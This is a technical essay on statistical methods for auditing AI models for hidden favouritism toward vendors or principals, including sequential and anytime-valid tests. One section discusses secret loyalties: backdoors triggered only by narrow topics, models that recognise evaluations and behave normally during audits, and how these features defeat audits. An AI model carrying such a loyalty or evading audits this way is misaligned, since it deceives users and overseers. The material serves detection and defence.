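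Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the true false alarm rates of five tests, each with a nominal level of 5%, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The ordinary McNemar test, which uses the normal approximation, averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, by at most 0.4 percentage points. For all the tests, these averages are lower than the rates that would be usual in practice, because in many of the scenarios success is almost certain or almost impossible.

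To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact McNemar test needed 49 pairs on average, the mid-p test 43 and the ordinary test 42. Fagerland and colleagues conclude that nobody should ever use the exact McNemar test.

That advice goes too far for audits. The mid-p test has no guaranteed limit on its false alarm rate. Its good record depends on the number of discordant pairs varying between audits, so that high false alarm rates at some numbers average out with low rates at others. With exactly 19 discordant pairs, a 14:5 split has a mid-p value of 0.041, but an unbiased model produces a split at least that lopsided 6.4% of the time. An auditor who always stops at 19 discordant pairs will therefore have a false alarm rate of 6.4%.

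Fagerland and colleagues also tested only the 5% level. At the 0.00025 threshold for 200 vendors, a result of 12 discordant pairs that all point the same way is significant under the mid-p test, although its probability is 0.00049, about twice the threshold. The mid-p test suits an audit of one entity with a fixed total number of pairs. For an accusation that a company will contest, an exact test with a well-chosen number of discordant pairs is easier to defend and loses little power.

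### Unconditional tests

For separate samples, the main dispute is whether to take the total number of shortlistings as given. Yates argued for this because the total affects how precise the comparison is but contains no error of its own, and because a test that rejects 5% of results for every possible total also rejects 5% overall. But since counts are whole numbers, a test can rarely reject exactly 5% of results for a given total, so it usually rejects less than 5%.

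Barnard proposed an alternative in *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (1945) and developed it in *Significance Tests for 2X2 Tables* (1947). An auditor decides how many probes to send with each name but not how many will end in a shortlisting. An unconditional test therefore considers every result those probes could have produced, including results with a different total number of shortlistings. The test's false alarm rate depends on the model's unknown shortlisting rate, so the auditor uses the highest false alarm rate across all possible shortlisting rates. The auditor also needs a rule for ranking results by how extreme they are. Barnard observed that no ranking is obviously right and built his from three mathematical criteria.

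Boschloo found a simpler solution in *Raised conditional level of significance for the 2 × 2‐table* (1970). He still ranked results by Fisher's p-value, but raised the threshold for significance as far as the limit on the overall false alarm rate allows, which in small samples often means doubling it. With 10 probes per name, Fisher's test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most about 1.3% of the time. If the auditor instead reports a bias whenever Fisher's p-value is 7.0% or lower, that maximum rises to 4.1%. A result of 8 shortlistings against 3 is then significant at the 5% level. *Nearly exact sample size calculation for powerful non-randomized tests* (2015) compared several such methods and found that Boschloo's had the best power against almost all alternatives.

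The unconditional test is a reasonable choice for an unpaired audit because Barnard's description matches how such an audit works, though someone who accepts Yates's argument will object that the p-value depends on results with totals that the auditor never observed. Unconditional tests also exist for matched pairs. The one that Fagerland and colleagues tried performed about as well as the mid-p test in the scenarios they examined and kept a guaranteed false alarm rate, but it is much more complicated to calculate.

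### Randomized tests

A randomized test uses the whole significance level by deciding borderline results at random. With 18 discordant pairs, the auditor always reports a bias at a 14:4 split or a more uneven one, and reports one 29% of the time at 13:5. The false alarm rate is then exactly 5%. Power is 58%, the same as for a randomized test with 17 pairs, so the dip between 17 and 18 pairs disappears.

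The objection to randomized tests is that two auditors with identical data could reach opposite conclusions, and no company would accept an accusation that depended on a random draw. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows how to report the probability of rejection instead of making the draw. In one of its examples, that probability is always 0, 0.94 or 1. Fixing the random number at 0.5 instead of drawing it gives the mid-p value. For audits, the randomized test is mainly useful as a benchmark for how much power a test loses because the counts are discrete.

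### Leaving out tests that could never be significant

When an auditor tests many vendors, the floor on the p-value can also help. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) notes that exact tests often become even more conservative when a correction for multiple testing ignores discreteness. In 1990 Tarone proposed a correction that accounts for it. A vendor whose floor is above the threshold cannot cause a false alarm, so the auditor can leave it out of the count that divides the significance level. *CALDERA*, a method for searching bacterial genomes, gives a short proof based on the fact that the chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests, and such a vendor adds zero to that sum.

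The threshold and the number of vendors that count depend on each other. Tarone's procedure, as Zhu and Guo (2017) state it in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, finds the smallest whole number k for which at most k vendors have a floor of 0.05 ÷ k or lower. The auditor then tests every vendor at a threshold of 0.05 ÷ k. For McNemar tests, the floor depends only on the number of discordant pairs, so the auditor can calculate it without looking at which name each pair favours.

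Suppose the auditor sends 50 probe pairs for each of the 200 vendors, and each pair has a 20% chance of being discordant. On average, about 58 vendors will have 12 or more discordant pairs. If exactly 58 do, k = 58 and the threshold rises from 0.00025 to 0.00086. The gain in power is small in absolute terms. For a vendor with 16 discordant pairs, a 15:1 split is now significant as well as 16:0, and power against a 75:25 bias rises from 1% to 6%. The other 142 vendors had no chance of a significant result, so the auditor should list them as untestable rather than unbiased.

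Tarone's procedure can also reject a hypothesis at a strict level but not at a looser one. Suppose vendor A has 26 discordant pairs that split 19:7, with a p-value of 0.029, and vendor B has only 6 discordant pairs, so its p-value cannot fall below 0.031. At an overall level of 5%, k is 2 and the threshold is 0.025, so the auditor does not report vendor A. At 3%, vendor B can no longer reach significance, so k is 1, the threshold is 0.03, and the auditor reports vendor A. Zhu and Guo describe a repair by Hommel and Krummenauer, who reject a hypothesis if Tarone's procedure would reject it at the chosen level or any stricter one.

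Zhu and Guo's own method calculates, for each vendor, the probability that an unbiased model would produce a p-value as low as the one being corrected. The sum of these probabilities is the corrected p-value. For vendor A's result, vendor A contributes 0.029 and vendor B contributes nothing, so the corrected p-value is 0.029 and the auditor reports a bias at the 5% level. Zhu and Guo prove that this method controls the chance of any false alarm however the tests depend on one another, and that it rejects every hypothesis that Tarone's procedure or the repaired version rejects.

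## Searching many entities for the few that are affected

An auditor who suspects one vendor needs about 157 probe pairs to detect a 10-point bias, but one with no suspect must test all 200 vendors. If the model favours 4 of them, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the audit will flag about 10 of the 196 clean vendors and 3 of the 4 favoured ones. About three-quarters of the flagged vendors will therefore be clean.

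### The cost of testing every entity

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by lowering the threshold for each vendor to 0.00025. In the sample size formula, 3.66 then replaces 1.96:

(3.66 + 0.84)² × 0.20 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 405 pairs per vendor

The whole audit needs about 81,000 pairs, mainly because there are 200 vendors to test. The correction multiplies the number of pairs per test by only 2.6. The table extends the calculation to other lists, using Żatuchin's price of half a cent per call.

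| Entities on the list | Pairs per entity | Total pairs | Cost of the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 157 | $1.60 |
| 25 | 309 | 7,700 | $77 |
| 200 | 405 | 81,000 | $810 |
| 2,000 | 511 | 1.0 million | $10,200 |
| 10,000 | 585 | 5.8 million | $58,500 |

Testing 10,000 entities instead of 200 requires 44% more pairs per entity and 72 times as many pairs in total. The correction for testing more entities grows slowly because large chance fluctuations are so rare that a slightly higher threshold excludes most of them.

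Changing the design reduces the number of calls more than changing the correction does. The auditor can send each bid under all 200 names and compare each vendor with the average of the other 199, instead of giving each vendor its own control. That average has almost no noise of its own, so the comparison has half the variance of a pair, provided that the answers to one bid vary independently. The audit then needs about 204 bids, or 41,000 calls instead of 162,000. The design also removes the risk of choosing a control vendor that the model happens to disfavour, which would make all 200 vendors look favoured.

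Auditors who will accept a few false accusations if most are correct can limit the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes it as suited to rare but strong signals. The auditor sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k ÷ N, where q is the chosen limit, and reports the k entities with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most q.

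In the vendor example, with q at 5% and three or four vendors found, the threshold rises from 0.00025 to between 0.00075 and 0.001. The audit then needs about 350 pairs per vendor instead of 405. If the model favoured 40 vendors instead of 4, the audit would need only about 240. The procedure therefore reduces the required sample size least when the bias is narrow.

Both methods need valid p-values. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) instead uses shuffled data to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. Its procedure, JANUS, looks for properties of test questions, such as length, that go with higher or lower error rates. JANUS makes "decoys" by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions, which breaks any real link to the errors. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the expected number of chance findings, estimated from the decoys,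 is at most 10% of the number of real properties that pass. Each property that passes must also show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on a separate set of questions.

The procedure is unreliable with few decoys. In a setup with 41 properties and 100 decoys, JANUS selected at least one property 23% of the time when none had any link to the errors, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The estimated number of false findings is zero when the largest difference among the 41 real properties exceeds all 100 decoys. If the properties were independent, this would happen by chance 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. With 1,000 decoys, JANUS's false selection rate fell to about 10%.

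The check on separate questions cut the 23% to 8.5%, but JANUS has little power with 115 to 160 questions per audit. It confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points in at most 10% of simulations, and it needed a difference of 36 to 47 points for 80% power. JANUS confirmed no pattern on either of two public benchmarks, but Repantis and colleagues accept that real differences of 5 to 15 points could exist there. For matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, decoys add nothing, because the auditor already knows the exact distribution of discordant pairs when there is no bias.

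### Why averaging over all entities fails

Pooling all the pairs into one test avoids multiple testing, but detecting the average shift of 0.2 points then takes about 390,000 pairs, almost five times as many as testing every vendor separately with the Bonferroni correction. If the model favours two vendors and disfavours two others by the same amount, the average shift is zero and the pooled test cannot detect the bias with any number of pairs.

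Biases cancel in this way among employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 invented applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, up to about 1,000 per company. On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, after correcting for sampling noise.

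Kline and colleagues found this with a test for heterogeneity, which checks whether all the companies have the same gap. They took each company's gap, subtracted the average gap, divided by the company's standard error, squared the result and added up the squares. Squaring stops opposite biases from cancelling. If all 108 companies had the same gap, the sum would average 107 and exceed 132 only 5% of the time. The sum was 205 for gender and 276 for race.

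The heterogeneity test works well when many entities differ, as the companies did, but when only a few differ, their squares have to stand out against the noise from all the others. In the vendor example, it needs about 280 pairs per vendor for 80% power. The Bonferroni test needs only about 208 for an 80% chance of flagging at least one of the four favoured vendors, and it also identifies which vendor was flagged.

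### Detecting a bias without identifying its target

An auditor who only wants to know whether the model favours anyone can look at all the p-values together. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea with a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant results with the share expected by chance:

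score at level α = √N × (share significant at α − α) ÷ √[α × (1 − α)]

A score of 2 or more suggests that some effects are real. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 108 companies had a significant gender gap at the 5% level, which gives a score of 3.81. The score shows that some companies discriminate by gender but not which ones. When the researchers limited the false discovery rate to 5%, they could name only one company, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

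Tukey's score at the 5% level can miss a narrower bias. Even if all 4 favoured vendors had significant results, about 10 clean ones would too, and the score would average only 1.2. At the 0.5% level, only about one clean vendor would be significant, and the score would average 4.0. The auditor doesn't know the best level in advance, so Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, take the highest score over a range of levels and call it higher criticism. Because it is a maximum, it needs a higher cut-off than 2. In their later simulations with 1,000 tests, the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate was 4.8, or 3.2 for a version that ignores p-values below 1 in 1,000.

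The mathematician Yuri Ingster had already worked out how strong rare effects must be for any test to detect them. In Donoho and Jin's notation, there are N independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1. Clean entities have an average score of 0. A share N^(−β) of the entities have an average score of √(2r × ln N), where β measures how rare the affected entities are and r how strong the effect is. As N grows, reliable detection is possible only if r lies above the detection boundary:

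- r > β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

Every test fails below the boundary, but higher criticism succeeds above it even when the auditor doesn't know r or β. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg methods do as well as higher criticism when β is above ¾ but require stronger effects when β is lower. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails at every β above ½ if r is below 1, because the noise from the clean entities outweighs the few real effects.

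Identifying the affected entities requires a stronger effect than detecting that some exist. To identify most of them without making more false accusations than correct ones, the auditor needs a threshold that most affected entities exceed but fewer than N^(1−β) clean ones do. This requires r > β.

For 4 vendors in 200, β is 0.74. The detection boundary is at r = 0.24, which is an effect of 1.6 standard errors. A vendor audit reaches it with about 50 pairs per vendor. Identifying most of the favoured vendors requires r > 0.74, or about 156 pairs per vendor. Because β is close to ¾, higher criticism has almost no theoretical advantage over Bonferroni here. Higher criticism would help more if the model slightly favoured about 14 of the 200 vendors, which corresponds to β = ½.

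The boundary is a poor guide to sample size because it describes what happens as N goes to infinity. With 200 vendors and 50 pairs each, a Bonferroni audit has only about a 12% chance of flagging any vendor, compared with 5% if the model has no bias. Donoho and Jin warn that the N needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one of their examples, even with ten billion tests, an effect above the boundary has an expected score below the approximate cut-off.

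The theory also assumes that the scores are independent, normally distributed and equally shifted for every affected entity. Donoho and Jin's review reports that higher criticism can perform badly when scores are strongly correlated. Scores in a vendor audit are correlated if they are all calculated from the same control answers. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence between the tests.

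The normality assumption fails when the auditor has only a few yes-or-no outcomes per entity, a case studied in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2015). Under the paper's null hypothesis, every outcome is a fair coin toss, as each discordant pair is for an unbiased model. If the number of tosses per entity is far below the logarithm of the number of entities, no test can detect a rare effect, however strong it is. With a single toss per entity, no test can detect even a common effect.

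If each vendor had five discordant pairs, about 12 of the 196 clean vendors would have all five pointing the same way by chance. Four vendors that the model favours every time would raise the count to about 16, which is within the normal range of variation. The audit that spreads 1,000 probe pairs over 200 vendors has only about one discordant pair per vendor, so even clever pooling of the results will not make the favouritism detectable.

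### Using all the results to judge each entity

Empirical Bayes methods use the results from all entities to estimate how common and how large the biases are, then use that estimate to interpret each entity's result. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) applies this to studies like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, in which each employer received about four applications. If an employer calls back both white applicants and neither Black applicant, that is weak evidence of discrimination on its own, because two callbacks would fall this way one time in six if race made no difference.

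Data from the other employers in the study strengthen the evidence against an employer that called back only the two white applicants. Kline and Walters estimate that, of employers with two callbacks, at most 56% treat the races equally, and 34% called back exactly the two white applicants. An employer that treats the races equally would make that choice with probability 1/6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an employer that made it does not discriminate is therefore at most 1/6 × 0.56 ÷ 0.34, or 27%.

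They then analysed a larger experiment on recent college graduates. In their preferred model, 17% of employers discriminate by race, and an audit with 10 applications per job could catch 7% to 10% of them while accusing fewer than 0.2% of employers that don't discriminate. Out of 1,000 employers, the audit would make 12 to 17 correct accusations and fewer than 2 false ones. Accusing every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would instead produce many more accusations, most of them false.

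These results depend on how common discrimination is. If only 2% of 1,000 employers discriminated, the same share as the 4 favoured vendors in 200, the same detection and error rates would give at most 2 correct accusations and up to 2 false ones. The results also depend on the choice of model. For an employer in the same experiment who called back only the two white applicants, the probability of discrimination is 62% under their preferred model and at least 85% under their calculation with weaker assumptions.

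The experiment with 108 companies had far more data on each employer. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. To decide which companies to name, they used a method by John Storey that is less cautious than Benjamini–Hochberg. It uses the number of large p-values to estimate roughly how many companies are clean, since the p-values of clean companies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For race, the estimate was at most 39% of companies. With this estimate and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, they could name 23 companies, about one of which should be falsely accused.

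For gender, up to 83% of companies could be free of discrimination, and the method identified only one company as discriminating. The number identified also depends on how the p-values are calculated. When they were calculated by reshuffling the applicants' race and gender labels, the same limit gave 35 companies for race and 8 for gender.

Even about 1,000 applications per company leave a lot of uncertainty. Among the 23 named companies, standard errors ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of the companies by their bias against Black applicants. They ranked one company below another only when the evidence was strong enough, which for a single pair means a probability of at least 80% that it was more biased. The data supported three grades, with two companies in the worst. When they also used each company's industry,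 which explains about half of the variation between companies, they found four grades, with five companies in the worst.

An auditor can group vendors in the same way, for example by country if the model may favour one country's vendors. Suppose the 200 vendors come from 20 countries, 10 from each. If all four favoured vendors are from the same country, a test of country averages needs about 37,000 pairs in total, less than half of the 81,000 needed to test each vendor separately. If they are from four different countries, the test of country averages needs about 600,000. Grouping helps only if the auditor correctly guesses what the favoured entities have in common.

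The vendor example also shows that a p-value can mislead when few entities are affected. Suppose a vendor has 20 discordant pairs that split 15:5, which is significant at the 5% level. That split is about 14 times as likely for a favoured vendor as for a clean one. But there are 49 clean vendors for every favoured one, so the probability that this vendor is favoured is 22%. If the pairs split 18:2 instead, the probability is 88%.

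This calculation assumes the auditor knows that 2% of vendors are favoured. A real audit has to estimate that share, which is difficult because a few favoured vendors barely change the overall distribution of p-values. For gender discrimination, the 95% confidence interval for the share of companies that do not discriminate extended to 100%, although other tests on the same data showed clearly that some do. Empirical Bayes methods are therefore weakest for the rare biases that a targeted audit looks for.

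### Entities that nobody tests

Every method so far assumes that the favoured entities are on the auditor's list. Suppose the model could be asked about 10,000 vendors and favours 4 of them. If the auditor tests 200 at random, with however many probes each, the chance that at least one favoured vendor is among them is:

1 − (1 − 200 ÷ 10,000)⁴ ≈ 8%

An auditor needs a list of about 3,300 vendors to have an 80% chance of including at least one favoured vendor, and about 9,500 to have an 80% chance of including all four.

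With a fixed budget, testing more vendors means less statistical power for each one. If 81,000 pairs go to 200 random vendors at 405 pairs each, the chance of catching a favoured vendor is about 6%. Testing 270 vendors with 300 pairs each, or 162 vendors with 500 pairs each, gives almost the same result. Testing every vendor on a list briefly and then concentrating on the most suspicious ones can use the budget more efficiently, but it also misses any vendor not on the list.

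Auditors rarely have to choose vendors at random. If they can name 200 vendors with a 90% chance of including a given favoured vendor, and the test of each vendor has 80% power, the chance of detecting the bias towards it rises to 72%. Knowing who would benefit from a bias, or who could have influenced the model, therefore helps more than running more probes.

### Searching over activation conditions

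A bias that appears only in certain circumstances makes the search larger, because the auditor has to find the right combination of entity and condition. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. To find this behaviour, an auditor has to ask about the right topics and look for the right person.

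Suppose the model favours its four vendors only under one of 20 equally common conditions. If the prompts mix all 20 conditions, the shift averages half a point, and testing all 200 vendors takes about 32 million pairs. If the auditor instead lists the conditions and tests each vendor under each one separately, there are 4,000 combinations, but the shift is the full 10 points in the four affected combinations. Each combination needs about 540 pairs, or 2.2 million in total. The separate tests cost about $22,000 in calls, compared with more than $300,000 for the mixed prompts.

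The saving depends on having the right condition on the list, and lists of conditions grow faster than lists of entities. Twenty yes-or-no features of a prompt give 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. A bias that requires three particular features at once would appear in about one prompt in eight even if each feature were present half the time, and in one in 1,000 if each were present a tenth of the time.

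Auditors who know the activation condition can still miss the misbehavior if they don't know which entity it targets. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who knew the condition but not the politician did not detect the misbehavior with any of five fixed sets of prompts.

### Whether a short list of principals is enough

The search looks more manageable for secret loyalties, because few actors have both the motive and the means to plant one. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee (2026) argues that this makes secret loyalties easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials of certain states and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to the training infrastructure brings the list to 500 to 2,000 names. He argues that auditors can work through either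 list by testing the model for loyalty to each name.

A large AI company could afford to test a list of 2,000 principals, even for a small bias. For a 10-point bias at 20% discordance, testing 25 principals takes about 7,700 pairs and costs $77 in calls, while testing 2,000 takes about a million pairs and costs about $10,000. Testing 2,000 principals for a 2-point bias would cost 25 times as much, or about $256,000.

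Writing the prompts is harder. Banerjee says the tests should be highly realistic versions of the situations in which a loyal model would misbehave. Detecting a 10-point bias toward one of 25 principals takes about 309 different scenarios, and repeating a few scenarios many times would not be a substitute. A scenario that suits a head of state may also not suit an engineer at an AI company.

Activation conditions are the larger problem. Banerjee describes an attacker who trains a model to behave normally on 99% of queries but to nudge users toward North Korea's point of view when they discuss the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. If the auditor used ordinary queries, a 10-point bias would average only a tenth of a point, and testing 25 principals would take about 77 million pairs instead of 7,700. In this case the principal's identity suggests which topics to try, so a competent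 auditor would avoid most of the extra testing. The auditor would lose that advantage if the attacker chose a condition with no obvious connection to the principal.

The list may also have gaps that are hard to notice. A test that inserts only the principal's name would miss a model that helps its principal by favouring a front company or a political ally. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that models can sometimes detect an evaluation, so a loyal model could behave normally throughout the audit.

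Banerjee's other argument is that defenders need to catch each principal only once. After they trace a loyalty to an insider, the company can fire that person, prosecutors can bring charges, and other AI companies can refuse access. He concedes that this works less well against states. It also requires knowing who is responsible, and a statistical audit does not show that. If an audit finds a statistically significant bias toward a chief executive, the executive may have ordered it, an employee may have planted it alone, or nobody may have planted it.

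Repeated audits would help if their failures were independent. An audit with 24% power, repeated on ten successive models that all carry the loyalty, would have a 94% chance of catching it at least once. But if the auditor misses the loyalty because no prompt meets the activation condition, an auditor who reuses those prompts on the next model will miss it again. Repetition also adds false alarms. If each audit has a 5% false alarm rate, ten audits of unbiased models have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

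## Testing in stages and stopping early

Most of the 81,000 probe pairs in the 200-vendor audit go to clean vendors, and many of those vendors look clean long before their 405 pairs run out. In a sequential design, the auditor examines results as they arrive and can drop such vendors early. The auditor must fix the stopping rules in advance, because repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value raises the false alarm rate.

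Suppose an auditor plans 157 pairs for one vendor, calculates the p-value after each fifth of the data, and reports a bias the first time it falls below 5%. Each look has a 5% false alarm rate on its own, but the rate for all five together is about 14%. (It would be 23% if the looks were independent, but each one includes the data from earlier looks.) Ten looks give about 19%. Across the 200 vendors, an auditor would flag about 28 clean vendors with five looks, instead of 10 with one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an auditor who never stops checking is certain to reach significance eventually, even if the model has no bias.

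### Wald's ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. The auditor tracks the ratio of how likely the results are if the model favours the vendor to how likely they are if it doesn't. In the running example, a discordant pair goes the vendor's way with probability 0.75 if the model favours the vendor and 0.5 if not, so each pair that goes the vendor's way multiplies the ratio by 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5. A discordant pair that goes the control's way multiplies it by 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. Pairs with two equal outcomes leave it unchanged.

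The ratio starts at 1. For a one-sided level of 0.00025, which covers favouritism but not disfavour, and 80% power, the rules are:

- flag the vendor when the ratio reaches 0.80 ÷ 0.00025 = 3,200
- drop the vendor when the ratio falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.99975, or about 0.2
- otherwise send another pair

Three discordant pairs in a row for the control end the test at 0.125. Flagging a vendor takes at least 20 discordant pairs.

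The average length follows from the logarithm of the ratio, which rises by 0.405 or falls by 0.693 with each discordant pair. For a clean vendor, the average step is −0.144 and the lower limit is −1.61, so the test lasts about 11 discordant pairs, or 56 probe pairs. For a favoured vendor, the average step is +0.131. The test ends at the upper limit of 8.07 four times in five and at the lower limit otherwise, so it averages 47 discordant pairs, or 234 probe pairs. The whole audit takes 196 × 56 + 4 × 234, or about 12,000 pairs. A fixed one-sided design with the same level and power needs 374 pairs per vendor, or about 75,000 in total.

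These averages are approximate because Wald's formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a limit. In practice it jumps past the limit, since one unfavourable pair halves it. Allowing for the jumps raises the averages to about 67 and 260 pairs and the total to about 14,000. The jumps also bring power to about 85% and the false alarm rate to slightly below 0.00025. Individual tests can take far more pairs than average, so a real audit needs a cap on the number of pairs per vendor.

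The saving is similar for smaller biases, although the totals grow quickly. The table uses Wald's approximations and 20% discordance.

| Bias the test is designed for | Average pairs, clean vendor | Average pairs, favoured vendor | Total for 200 vendors | Total for fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 56 | 234 | 12,000 | 75,000 |
| 5 points | 249 | 971 | 53,000 | 299,000 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 6,100 | 340,000 | 1.9 million |

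If the true bias is smaller than the auditor assumed, the test usually drops the vendor. In the 10-point design, the ratio tends to fall when the discordant pairs split more evenly than 63:37, which corresponds to a bias of about 5 points. The test has a 14% chance of flagging a vendor with a 5-point bias and a 5% chance with a 4-point bias. The fixed design has lower chances (9% and 4%), so early stopping does not explain the missed biases. A dropped vendor may therefore still be favoured by a few points.

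Early stopping makes it harder to find a bias that appears only under certain conditions. If one bid in 20 triggers the favouritism, a vendor dropped after 56 pairs has been tested on only about three bids that could reveal it. The test flags a vendor favoured this rarely in about one of every 2,000 audits. Since the early bids decide most tests, the auditor should at least put the bids in random order, so that the early ones do not all describe the same kind of contract.

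### A few planned looks

Checking after every pair is inconvenient when responses come back in batches or need human scoring. Group-sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, allow a few planned looks and set a stricter threshold at each. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed the best-known thresholds in 1979. For five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided level of 5%, they are:

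| Share of data collected | Stop and report a bias if p is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.041 |

The early thresholds are so strict that the final one stays close to 5%, and the maximum sample grows by only about 3%. For one vendor with a 10-point bias, the maximum rises from 157 pairs to about 161, while the average falls to about 130. The first look is unlikely to stop the test here, because 32 pairs yield only about six discordant ones, and six cannot produce a p-value below 0.031, which is too high to stop at that stage.

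Alpha spending keeps the timing of interim looks flexible by fixing only how much of the false alarm rate may be used up by the time a given share of the data is in. A common O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function allows 0.2% by the time 40% of the data is in, 1.1% by 60% and 2.8% by 80%.

These thresholds end a test early only when the results show a bias. To save pairs on clean vendors, the auditor adds a futility rule, which stops a test that has little chance of becoming significant. That chance, called conditional power, depends on what the auditor assumes about the remaining pairs. If the discordant pairs are evenly split at the halfway point, the chance of a significant final result is about 21% if the bias is really 10 points, but only 0.6% if the vendor is clean. A rule based on the trend so far therefore drops vendors sooner than one that assumes a 10-point bias, including some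 vendors that the model favours. Stopping for futility lowers power but cannot add false alarms, as long as the auditor does not relax the other thresholds to compensate.

### Tests by betting

Some auditors cannot plan in advance when they will check their results. They may want to add pairs after a borderline result, or stop when the money runs out. Anytime-valid tests control the false alarm rate under any stopping rule, including one the auditor makes up during the audit.

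In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) explain such tests as bets against the hypothesis of no bias. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each discordant pair, stakes half of the current wealth at even odds that the pair will favor the vendor. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so the wealth is identical to Wald's ratio. If the model is unbiased, the bets are fair and no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore report a bias whenever the wealth is at least 20 (for α = 0.05) or 4,000 (for α = 0.00025). The wealth when the auditor stops is called an e-value.

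This freedom sacrifices some power. A split of 15:5 has a two-sided exact p-value of 4.1%, but it brings the wealth to only 13.7, short of the 20 needed. At the 0.00025 level, the test needs about 325 pairs on average to detect a favoured vendor. When the vendor is clean, the test may never end by itself, so the auditor must decide when to give up. If the auditor gives up when the wealth falls to 0.2, the procedure becomes Wald's test again, with a slightly higher upper limit.

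The best stake depends on the true split. For a 75:25 split it is half the wealth, but if the true split is 60:40, betting half tends to shrink the wealth even though the vendor is favoured. The best stake would then be one-fifth of the wealth, and reaching 4,000 would take about 2,060 probe pairs. The auditor can use earlier pairs to choose the stake, and the test stays valid as long as each stake is set before its outcome is known.

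Richter and colleagues apply the method to changes between two versions of a model. A small neural network learns the bets from the earlier scores, and a tolerance setting lets the auditor ignore changes below a chosen size. They removed the safety training from three open-weight models by fine-tuning, saved ten altered versions of each, and scored the toxicity of the outputs. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But this kind of fine-tuning changes answers to many prompts, so the result is weak evidence about how well the test would detect a shift confined to a few names.

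### Letting earlier answers choose the next probe

Betting tests also stay valid when the auditor uses past results to choose the next prompt. Zhou and colleagues use this property to look for failure modes, which they define as groups of queries that make up at least 5% of use and on which a system's accuracy falls below a threshold. They run two tests together. One tests the claim that the system has no failure mode, and the other tests the claim that this particular auditor will find one. Rejecting the second claim means the system has passed this audit. The researchers prove that no valid test can reject the second claim with useful power before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance.

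Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did badly in chemistry by assigning right and wrong answers to 448 science questions. An auditor told in advance where the failures were could reach a conclusion in 15 to 25 observations. An auditor that learned from the question texts did better than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues also audited a tool that extracts social information, such as housing status, from clinical notes. The tool's agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst ones.

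The samples were very small because the failures were very large. In the worst simulated case, chemistry accuracy was 25% to 40% against a threshold of 85%. If accuracy were 75%, even an auditor who knew where to look would need about 90 observations on average. The 5% minimum for a failure mode can also exclude a targeted bias. If bids are spread evenly over 200 vendors, favouritism toward four of them affects 2% of bids, too few to count. A pass shows that a system is sound in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

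*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that chooses prompts adaptively to estimate the gap between two groups in how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, scored from 0 to 1. BAFA trains two imitation models that match all of the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the texts where the two imitations disagree most.

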